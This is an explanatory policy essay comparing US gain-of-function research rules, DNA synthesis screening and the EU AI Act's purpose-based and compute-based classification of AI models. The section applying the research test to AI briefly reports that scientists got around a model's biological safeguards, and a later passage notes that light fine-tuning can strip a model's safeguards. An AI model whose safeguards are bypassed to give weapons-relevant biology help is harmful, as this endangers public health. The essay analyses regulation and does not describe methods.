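In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. They wanted to understand how the virus might become a pandemic threat, which is a peaceful purpose. But the virus could have escaped from the laboratory, or someone hostile could have copied the method. Researchers voluntarily suspended such work for about a year during the controversy that followed.

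A purpose test could not have separated this experiment from harmless ones, since nearly every project in the field has a good purpose. Official definitions now include a legitimate purpose. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines dual-use research as work "conducted for legitimate purposes" whose results people can use for good or harm.

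A foreseeable-use test also depends on something scientists have a chance of knowing. A virologist can often say whether an experiment is likely to make a virus spread more easily, even though she can't know which strangers will read her paper.

### From a list of 15 agents to any agent

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set up regular review of federally funded work with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus. Reviewers looked for projects that involved any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent resistant to treatment. They then judged whether the project was "reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge or products that someone could "directly" misapply to pose a significant threat. The word "directly" excluded research that might help a weapon maker only after years of further work.

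The short list made the policy easy to apply, but a laboratory could make an unlisted virus more dangerous without this review. The government widened the test in 2024 and again in 2026:

| | 2012 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | 15 listed agents and toxins | A longer list, plus any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or would after modification | Any biological agent |
| Outcomes of concern | Seven | Nine for listed agents, four for pandemic pathogens | Seven |
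| Required likelihood | "Reasonably anticipated" | "Reasonably anticipated", now with a definition | "Substantial risk" for a ban, a lower likelihood for review |
| Result | Review and precautions | Review and precautions | A ban on federal funding, or review in less certain cases |

Under the 2024 definition, an outcome is reasonably anticipated if experts in the field would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but technically possible but highly unlikely outcomes don't count. The 2024 policy also replaced "directly" with a more concrete test of whether someone could misuse the results with at most minor modification.

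Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and found it clearer than the old guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump issued an executive order that led to its replacement.

### The 2026 definition word by word

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The phrase means work on a biological agent, if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

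- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules;
- disrupting a helpful immune response or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
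- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The definition opens with "research with a biological agent", which excludes very little. A biological agent is any microorganism, or component of one, that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment. Bread mould would qualify because it spoils food, so the rest of the definition has to distinguish it from agents such as pandemic viruses.

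"Seeks" is a purpose test, but it concerns the immediate aim of the experiment. A team that makes a flu virus more transmissible to design a better vaccine still seeks greater transmissibility. The weapons treaties would treat that project as peaceful because of its final purpose. Judges Alsup and Chhabria similarly disagreed over whether to judge an AI company's downloads separately or by the training they served.

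The word "achieves" refers to the results of the research, regardless of what anyone wanted or expected. Suppose a student testing a new drug finds that the surviving bacteria have become resistant to a standard antibiotic. If the change could have serious consequences for society, her team must stop immediately and tell the university and its funder within 24 hours. Because no one can apply this part of the test in advance, researchers have to keep evaluating their work after it starts.

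The phrase "has a substantial risk of achieving" sets a foreseeable-use test. It covers a team that doesn't want a dangerous strain and hasn't yet produced one, but is likely enough to produce one. The policy doesn't define "substantial".

Any one of these three conditions, which cover purpose, result and risk, is enough to meet the definition. The 2024 policy covered results that had occurred or that experts anticipated, but had no separate condition for what the researcher sought.

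The final condition, about consequences, narrows the definition again, though the word "could" sets a low threshold. The U.S. Government gives the example of an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system can't function properly. Large trade losses in an important farm product can also count, as can an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous to release. A footnote says officials should weigh possible benefits for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, against the possible harm. It doesn't explain how much benefit would exclude an experiment from the definition.

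### Cases that need review

A second tier covers "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. The government can fund this research after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure it doesn't meet the definition of the prohibited kind.

The standard for "potential" repeats the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated" almost word for word, including the requirement of a non-trivial likelihood. Research that would have needed review under the old standard can therefore fall into the second tier, and a higher but unspecified likelihood moves it into the prohibited tier. Suppose experts put the chance of a more transmissible strain at 1 in 10,000 for one experiment, 5% for another and 60% for a third. The first probably needs no review, the second probably does, and the third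 is probably ineligible for federal money. The policy gives no percentages, so two careful committees could classify a 20% chance differently.

A threshold based on likelihood can also miss rare disasters. Experts might reasonably call a 1-in-10,000 outcome "highly unlikely", but if that outcome were a pandemic that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths.

The lead researcher makes the first assessment and attests to it in writing. If the project may fall into either tier, she and a university committee of at least five members prepare a preliminary analysis of its risks and benefits. A project that a funder is seriously considering also needs a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The review body should normally make its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. Its members will include experts in microbiology, medicine, ethics, cybersecurity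 and law enforcement, among other fields, and the government will publish their names.

A university that breaks the rules, or a researcher who fails to "recognize and report" an unexpected dangerous result, can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years. Award contracts must also state that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions, which makes it easier to sue a university for fraud if it submits a false attestation.

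These penalties give researchers a reason to report doubtful cases. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project is *not* covered. A cautious virologist may send a harmless project for review, or study something else.

### What agencies have done since July

Institutions can't apply much of this without further instructions. The funding agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, until November, to issue guidance for research institutions. The policy gives department heads 180 days, until January 2027, to issue their own guidance.

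The National Institutes of Health (NIH) summarised the policy in a notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and promised guidance by the 120-day deadline. Projects it had already flagged under the 2025 executive order would stay paused until it had set its own requirements, which it does not appear to have published by early December. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a separate draft from August, proposes new biosafety rules for all biohazards but doesn't settle what "substantial risk" means.

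### Computer models and orders for DNA

The 2026 policy does not prohibit research done entirely on a computer (*in silico*), even if scientists develop models and use them to design new biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent based on that work. A university can therefore use federal money to train a model that predicts how mutations change a virus, but it needs to check the policy before using that money to build the virus.

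The main exception is research that involves an "entity of concern", such as an institution or individual that US officials have put on a list. The government won't fund this research even if it is purely computational. As with the June letter about Mythos and Fable, whether a computation is allowed can depend on who the user is.

Universities may still review computational research for compliance. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) states that the policy applies to all life sciences research, including *in silico* research. This is compatible with the exception, because a university has to evaluate a project before it can know that the project is purely computational. In 2024 the government only encouraged institutions to oversee models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The White House science office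 will now convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

The government has put a firmer duty on a later physical step, making the DNA, which is normally needed to turn a designed sequence into a working agent. On 5 November 2026 the White House released a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check both the customer and the sequence.

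A supplier has a named customer, a delivery address and a specific sequence to assess, which avoids much of the difficulty of judging what a general-purpose model is for. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological design tools.

The rule has two gaps. First, it is a condition of federal funding, like the one in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, so it doesn't bind buyers who receive none. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Second, AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools fail to recognise. The Congressional Research Service attributes this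 point to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now has to write the screening standards.

### Scientists' objections and the government's replies

Scientists mainly complain that the policy is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology said that it "broadly defines several categories of research" and that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, as CIDRAP reports in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than risk banning research that helps detect and treat disease.

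Lipsitch, who supports tighter control, says in Reardon's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy was meant to chill infectious disease research generally. She also objects to its reliance on foresight, since researchers often run an experiment because they can't predict the result (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, Huxiu, 2026, a Chinese translation of Reardon's report for *Science*).

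The projects that NIH paused in 2025 give her fears some support. About half of the 40 involve tuberculosis, according to Huxiu, although the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. The 2024 policy had expressly excluded the tuberculosis bacterium from its main list. Other paused projects studied antibodies and didn't work directly with pathogens. NIH paused the projects before the July definition existed, so reviewers could still let many of them resume.

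HHS, the US health department, replied that the policy preserves the development of vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests, and that officials should consider a project's consequences instead of consulting a limited list of pathogens. A list misses new and engineered agents, but the 2024 policy already covered unlisted pathogens if an experiment was likely to make them a pandemic threat. The government could therefore have closed most of that gap without abandoning lists.

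The policy's wording is less clear than the government promises. In ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's preparedness office describes the policy as a "single, clear standard" and denies any intention to impede basic or applied research. But the policy doesn't define "substantial risk". It also allows potential gain-of-function research after review, yet describes the required risk plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" such research. A researcher could reasonably wonder whether she may run the approved experiment or must redesign it until it has no gain-of-function potential.

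NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has a better argument, which is that the new body will make risk review more independent because funding agencies will no longer judge the risks of research they want to pay for. But the agencies set up the body, and they still make the final funding decision after receiving its recommendation. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asks in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another committee would fill and who chooses its members.

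Good guidance could answer many of these objections. If NIH published worked examples and explained why it put each one in its tier, a tuberculosis researcher could compare her project with them before applying. The 2024 policy came with illustrative examples and named kinds of work, such as routine surveillance and vaccine testing, that would not normally need the strictest review.

### Applying the test to AI models

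AI companies have the same difficulty with purpose as virologists, because a model built for good reasons can still develop a dangerous ability. Looking at users' purposes may not help either. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that "working scientists" had got around its models' biological safeguards. The company did not assert that they meant any harm.

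The three conditions in the 2026 definition could work for AI models. A developer *seeks* a dangerous ability if it trains a model to have it. It *achieves* one if tests show that the finished model has it, even if nobody wanted that result. It runs a *substantial risk* if experts would expect the ability to emerge from the planned training. The second condition would be the most useful, because a developer can test a model before release. A regulator could require the developer to stop work and report a dangerous result within 24 hours, as a laboratory must.

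Before training a general-purpose model, developers have a harder time predicting the result than virologists do before an experiment. Virologists can draw on earlier experiments with related viruses, whereas a new model may acquire many abilities at once. Experts might agree that it will be better at biology than earlier models but disagree about whether it will be good enough to help someone make a weapon.

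A foreseeable-use test for models has to specify whether it applies to one use or to all of them together, and this choice matters even more. For the chatbot provider discussed above, one conversation in ten million is an attempt to get help with a chemical weapon. If the test applies to a single conversation, such an attempt is highly unlikely and the non-trivial standard would exclude it, but across the whole service the provider would expect a thousand attempts a month. A related legal question is which misuses of a product its maker should have foreseen.

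Prior review also depends on a defined project. The reviewers of a flu experiment know the virus, the laboratory, the staff and the planned procedures, and they can tell the team to use a weakened strain. A chatbot's users decide what to do with it after any review has ended. Its benefits are just as hard to define in advance, and reviewers who counted them all would have to weigh email drafting and homework help against the chance of an epidemic.

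A 90-day review would suit some of an AI company's decisions much better than others. A plan to fine-tune a model on data about viral transmission has a team, a dataset and an expected result, much like a grant proposal. So does a plan to give verified laboratories access to a model with fewer biological safeguards. Publishing a model's weights is also a single decision. It deserves review beforehand because the company can't recall weights that people have downloaded, whereas a laboratory can stop an experiment that goes wrong.

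## The AI Act: intended purpose and the separate rules for general-purpose models

Under the EU's AI Act, most of a chatbot provider's duties depend on the purpose the provider gives the product, but the rules for the model inside it depend on what the model can do. The Act uses the amount of computation in the model's training as a guide to its capabilities.

### The manufacturer's purpose in product law

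The term "intended purpose" comes from EU product law. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems follow the EU's usual approach to product safety, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). Legislators set the essential requirements, and standards bodies and industry experts work out the technical detail. A manufacturer whose product meets the requirements puts a CE mark on it and can sell it throughout the EU.

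Engineers need to know a product's purpose before they can test it. A ladder maker can check that a ladder holds a painter, but not that it is safe for every use a buyer might invent, such as bridging two roofs. The AI Act also ties testing to purpose. Article 3(18) defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against thresholds that suit that purpose and use training data that is representative enough for it.

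Some of the leading cases on whose purpose determines how a product is regulated concern medical devices. In *Brain Products* (2012), the Dutch company BioSemi sold a device that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers used it to study cognition in healthy volunteers, and BioSemi stated in its promotional material that it was not for diagnosing or treating disease. A competitor, Brain Products, argued that the device needed a CE mark because a doctor could use it for diagnosis. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice disagreed and held that a manufacturer does not have to certify a product as a medical device if it did not conceive the product for medical use.

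The law firm Covington points out that this reasoning would let a manufacturer label a device for research and then sell it to a hospital for treating patients. The court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, had suggested that a product clearly meant by its nature for medical use alone should count as a medical device, whatever its maker wrote. The court did not elaborate on this suggestion. Mengozzi's test would not cover a chatbot anyway, because a chatbot is never suited to only one use.

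Five years later the Court of Justice applied the same approach to software in *Snitem* (*Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017)). France required certification for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. The French trade association Snitem and Philips France argued that software with a CE mark should not need a second approval. The court held that software is a medical device only if the manufacturer defines a "specifically medical" purpose for it, so use in a medical setting is not enough. A program that checks a patient's data for dangerous drug combinations has such a purpose, but a program that only stores patients' records does not, and neither does general-purpose software used in a hospital.

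The court also applied the device rules to mixed software module by module. If a package contains one module that checks doses and another that stores records, only the dose checker has to meet the device rules. The manufacturer must identify where each module begins and ends, which is possible because programmers write modules as separate pieces of code.

In July 2026 the court made clear that a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer's statements give it a medical purpose and it is objectively capable of performing one. The distributor Diagramm Halbach had sold blank patient wristbands to a German nursing service. Their maker, Zebra, had promoted them with statistics on medical errors and a checklist for giving the right drug to the right patient. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the court gave this material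 no weight because it helped to sell the bands without describing a medical use for them. The bands only identified patients, as a name badge would.

A capable language model would often pass that check on ability, so its classification would depend mostly on what the provider wrote about its use.

### From purpose to high-risk status

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use, as shown by the provider's instructions, marketing, statements and technical documentation. The wording closely follows that of the old medical-device directive, which referred to the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material.

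Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Many medical devices qualify. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives the examples of scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and sorting CVs for recruitment.

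The Annex III route is an any-purpose taint test, meaning that one listed purpose, such as hiring, is enough to make a system high-risk even if it isn't the system's main purpose. The consequence is milder than in the tax cases, where a company could lose an entire deduction, because a provider can still sell a high-risk system once it has met the requirements.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems listed in Annex III from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. A tool that converts CVs to a common format would probably qualify. The exception never covers profiling, which includes using personal data to predict how well someone will work, so a tool that ranks applicants would not qualify. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system.

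The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, added a sole-purpose test to the product route. An AI system "solely used" for purposes with no bearing on safety, such as convenience or service efficiency, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The exemption would cover software that only chooses the music in a lift, but not software that could open the doors between floors.

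### How general-purpose systems broke the scheme

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI. It assigned duties according to each system's intended purpose. The provider of a general system could argue that it had not intended any of the listed uses, even if thousands of employers later used the system for hiring.

The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, tried to close this gap in December 2022. Its text would have applied the high-risk requirements, with adaptations, to general-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk systems or as parts of them. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith and did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think people would misuse the system.

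Legislators dropped that rule from the final Act and gave general-purpose models their own chapter instead. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* describes the Act as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

This made it hard to classify products between the model and its final use, such as a chatbot sold for general office work. According to Recital 85, a general-purpose system can be high-risk by itself, but Article 6 has no special rule for deciding when it is.

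### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses (paragraph 12). This would apply in particular where the system's abilities make high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

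A provider that writes nothing about hiring would therefore be treated as if it had intended its system to be used for hiring. Excluding a use in one sentence of its terms of service would not be enough if its examples or marketing promoted that use. The limits would have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this "much-needed clarity", and interprets the draft as making every general-purpose system high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents.

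The Commission would also consider contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which Article 3(12) does not mention. That is sensible for chatbots, because providers often use the usage policy to explain what customers may do. An official could probably treat such a policy as a statement or an instruction anyway.

The draft is hard to reconcile with *Snitem*, in which general-purpose software was not covered by the medical device rules because its purpose was not specifically medical. The two approaches could give different results for the same product. Suppose a company sells an assistant for "any task" and never mentions medicine or hiring. If a doctor asks it about drug interactions, it is probably not a medical device under *Snitem*, so Article 6(1) does not make it high-risk on that ground. But if a supermarket uses it to rank job applicants, it was already high-risk under paragraph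 12 when the company sold it.

The Commission could defend the difference on the ground that the medical-device rules, as amended in 2007, expressly excluded general-purpose software, whereas the AI Act expressly covers general-purpose systems. A provider that tells employers to use its product for anything is also, in ordinary language, inviting them to use it for hiring.

A provider could reply that Article 3(12) refers to the use "as specified" in the provider's information, and that a brochure that never mentions hiring does not specify it. The provider could also argue that the Commission is bringing back much of the Council's 2022 rule, which legislators dropped. But the draft is narrower than that rule, because the Council started from what people might do with a system, whereas paragraph 12 depends on how the provider presents it.

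Foreseeability also has a limited role in the draft. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, so an official can't prove that a provider intended its system for hiring just by showing that the provider could have expected that use. Foreseeable uses can help the official interpret a vague description, but they can't override a clear and consistent one.

The Commission has stronger support for refusing to accept a bare exclusion. In *Diagramm Halbach*, the court read the manufacturer's information from the recipient's point of view. Osborne Clarke warns that deleting medical language from a product that falls within the device rules will not take it outside them. An employer who sees a "rank my candidates" button will reasonably conclude that the product is for ranking candidates, even if the terms of service exclude that use.

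Article 6(5) required the Commission to issue final guidelines by 2 February 2026. The Commission did not publish even the draft until 19 May, and it took comments until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). It plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, but does not appear to have done so by early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

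### The provider's description or the user's choice

The main alternative to paragraph 12 is to let the user's choice determine a system's purpose, so that a general assistant has no high-risk purpose until an employer uses it for hiring. *Regulating AI Agents* says it is unsettled whether a provider's description of a system is enough to avoid high-risk status or whether authorities may also consider how people use it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises providers of AI agents to ask what deployers will use their product for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable.

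Tying purpose to the user's choice would avoid much wasted work, because the work of preparing a system for a high-risk use would begin only when someone needed it. Most people who use a general assistant never rank job applicants with it. But if the assistant is high-risk when it goes on sale, its provider has to prepare it for hiring and for every other listed use the provider has not excluded, including exam scoring and credit decisions. For each use, the provider has to identify the risks, choose suitable test thresholds and check that the data is representative.

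Article 25(1)(c) gives this view some support. A deployer or another third party becomes the provider if they change a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The provision covers systems that were not high-risk before, "including a general-purpose AI system", so legislators must have expected at least some general-purpose systems to start outside the high-risk category.

But product safety law works mainly by requiring checks before sale. The employer decides how to use the system much later, when it can't change the training data or redesign the model. A provider could also earn a lot of money from hiring departments while leaving each of them to work out the safety rules alone. And Article 3(12) refers to the use intended "by the provider". The better reading is that a user's choice can make the user a provider under Article 25, but does not change what the original provider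 intended.

### One assistant and three sets of documents

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to businesses, and a supermarket uses it to score and rank 400 job applications, then interviews the top thirty applicants. This is a high-risk use because Annex III covers systems intended for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The outcome depends on the seller's documents, assuming that paragraph 12 stays in the final guidelines and the high-risk rules already apply.

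| What the company's documents contain | Is the assistant high-risk when sold? | Who has the provider's duties for hiring? |
|---|---|---|
| "Helps with any task at work", and nothing about hiring | Yes | The company |
| A ban on recruitment in the terms of service, but a template for ranking candidates on the website | Yes | The company |
| Consistent limits to drafting, translating and summarising, and a clear exclusion of ranking applicants | No | The supermarket, if it changes the intended purpose |

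With the first set of documents, the supermarket uses the assistant as the company intended, so it has only a deployer's duties.

In the second set, the company remains the provider because its template promotes the use it has banned. But the supermarket, as a deployer, must follow a high-risk system's instructions for use. If those instructions include the ban, the supermarket might breach this duty by using the system as the website suggests. It would be wise for the supermarket to get the contradiction resolved in writing before ranking anyone.

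With the third set, the supermarket can become the provider of a high-risk system even though it has never trained a model. Under Article 25(2), the company then stops being the provider of that system. The company would normally have to cooperate with the supermarket and give it the information it needs, but does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that no one may turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

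This is the weakest part of the scheme, because the company with the most knowledge can draft its exclusions so that nearly all the work falls to a customer who can't do it. The supermarket would probably have to stop ranking applicants or buy a product made for hiring. Either choice protects applicants if the supermarket knows the rule, but many small employers won't know it.

It is also unclear how much a deployer must do to "modify" an intended purpose. A shop manager who pastes a dozen CVs into the assistant one afternoon has used it outside its intended purpose, but has not obviously modified that purpose. The argument for modification is much stronger if head office writes standing instructions for scoring applicants, connects the assistant to the application form and uses it for every vacancy. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle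 the question.

Under Article 25, a company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. A distributor that rebrands a high-risk system takes on every provider duty, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Neither would apply if a software firm built a hiring tool on the company's model and sold it to the supermarket. The firm would be the provider of its own system from the start, and the supermarket would be the deployer. This arrangement probably fits the Act best, because the firm knows what its product is for and can test it on job applications.

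### Who must do what, and from when

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider must also make sure the system is accurate and secure enough, and must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. The provider of a hiring system can do this assessment without an outside body.

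As a deployer, the supermarket would have lighter duties. It would have to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent staff, monitor the system and keep its logs. It would also have to tell applicants that it was using the system to help make decisions about them. If it became the provider under Article 25, it would have the provider's duties as well as these.

Some deployers must also assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. This duty mainly covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, so a city council that used the assistant to rank job applicants would normally have to do the assessment, but an ordinary supermarket would not. The Commission is taking comments on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

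The dates depend on the type of duty:

| Duties | Who bears them | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose models | The model's provider | 2 August 2025 |
| Rules for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The supermarket can therefore rank applicants in December 2026 without meeting any of the Act's high-risk duties, although employment and data-protection law still apply. The Annex III rules were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development, according to the European Parliament.

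The Act also exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers update chatbots so often that the exemption may not cover them for long.

### Rules for models, whatever their purpose

The model chapter, Articles 51 to 56, applies to any general-purpose AI model placed on the EU market. The definition in Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a company can't avoid the chapter by selling a general model as a recipe helper.

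Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a numerical indicator. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. But a large model that only transcribes speech can exceed the threshold and still be too narrow to qualify, and a smaller model can be general enough.

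Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

For the usual kind of language model, developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training, and then by six. Three invented models show where the lines fall:

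| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Below the indicator |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | General-purpose model |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Presumed systemic risk |

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build systems on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of openly released models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

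Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and other security threats. Foreseeability matters here too, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and safety. Providers therefore have to consider uses when deciding what to test, even though legislators did not use purpose to decide which models to cover.

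Under the July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for any other. The company's duties generally cover only its own modification.

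Suppose the supermarket fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 50,000 old job applications of 1,000 tokens each. That takes about 2.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, or 1/300,000 of the compute used in the original training. This is far below the one-third threshold, so the supermarket has no duties under the model chapter. But it has given the model a new purpose and could well be the provider of a high-risk hiring system. Article 25 is needed as well because a change of purpose can require very little computation.

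### Training compute as a substitute for capability

Like the US control on model weights, a compute threshold does not depend on what the model is for. A developer can also estimate training compute before training starts, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips it has booked and for how long. Training compute tends to rise with ability, since developers generally get more capable models by training larger ones on more data.

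But the relationship between training computation and ability is loose and changes over time. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it, and distillation can give a small model some of a large one's abilities. The guidelines partly address this by counting the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. They do not count the computation a model uses to answer questions, although giving a model more time to reason can make it considerably better at hard problems.

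The fixed number also doesn't track the legal definition. "High-impact capabilities" are defined relative to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The threshold remains 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP until the Commission changes it, which Article 51 allows. Without a change, the presumption will cover more and more models that are far from the frontier.

The Act corrects for some of these errors by treating compute only as a presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has met or will meet the threshold, but it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results, the kinds of input and output it handles and its number of users. The 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold in the abandoned US control on model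 weights had no such flexibility.

The one-third rule has no comparable correction, and computation is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. A company could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny amount of fine-tuning. The model might become far more dangerous, but the company would not become its provider under the guidelines. The Commission probably wanted to spare the thousands of businesses that fine-tune models for harmless reasons. It could still have spared them if the rule had also covered modifications that remove safeguards.

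Compute thresholds also depend on honest reporting. According to Uuk, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. The signers want the EU to be able to verify figures such as compute use and evaluation results. Meanwhile, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents their models caused and what they changed afterwards. Answers to such questions may be better evidence of a model's dangers than its training compute.

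Even perfect figures would not help the supermarket's applicants much. A model provider could meet all its duties under Article 55 by testing whether the model helps with cyberattacks or weapons, and the model could still rank older applicants unfairly. Under the Act, whoever is the provider of the hiring system has to test the model on job applications.

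## Foreseeable misuse and missing safeguards

Lawmakers often make a supplier's responsibility for a harmful use depend on both whether the use was foreseeable and whether the supplier took reasonable steps against it. For example, a bleach manufacturer knows that some toddlers will try to drink its product. The manufacturer could sell bleach in lemonade bottles if the law considered only its intentions, and couldn't sell bleach at all if it were responsible for every use it could foresee. Under the combined test, it would normally avoid responsibility by fitting a child-resistant cap and printing a warning, even though a few children will still get the bottle open.

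The safeguards half of the test matters most for versatile products. The more a product can do, the more misuses its maker can foresee, so a foundation model would nearly always fail a test of foreseeability alone. Under the combined test, the provider can keep selling the model for its lawful uses if it takes reasonable steps against harmful ones. The combined test is stricter than *Cox*, which lets a supplier ignore misuse it knows about, but more lenient than the US research policy, under which some foreseeable outcomes rule out federal funding altogether.

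### Misuse in risk management

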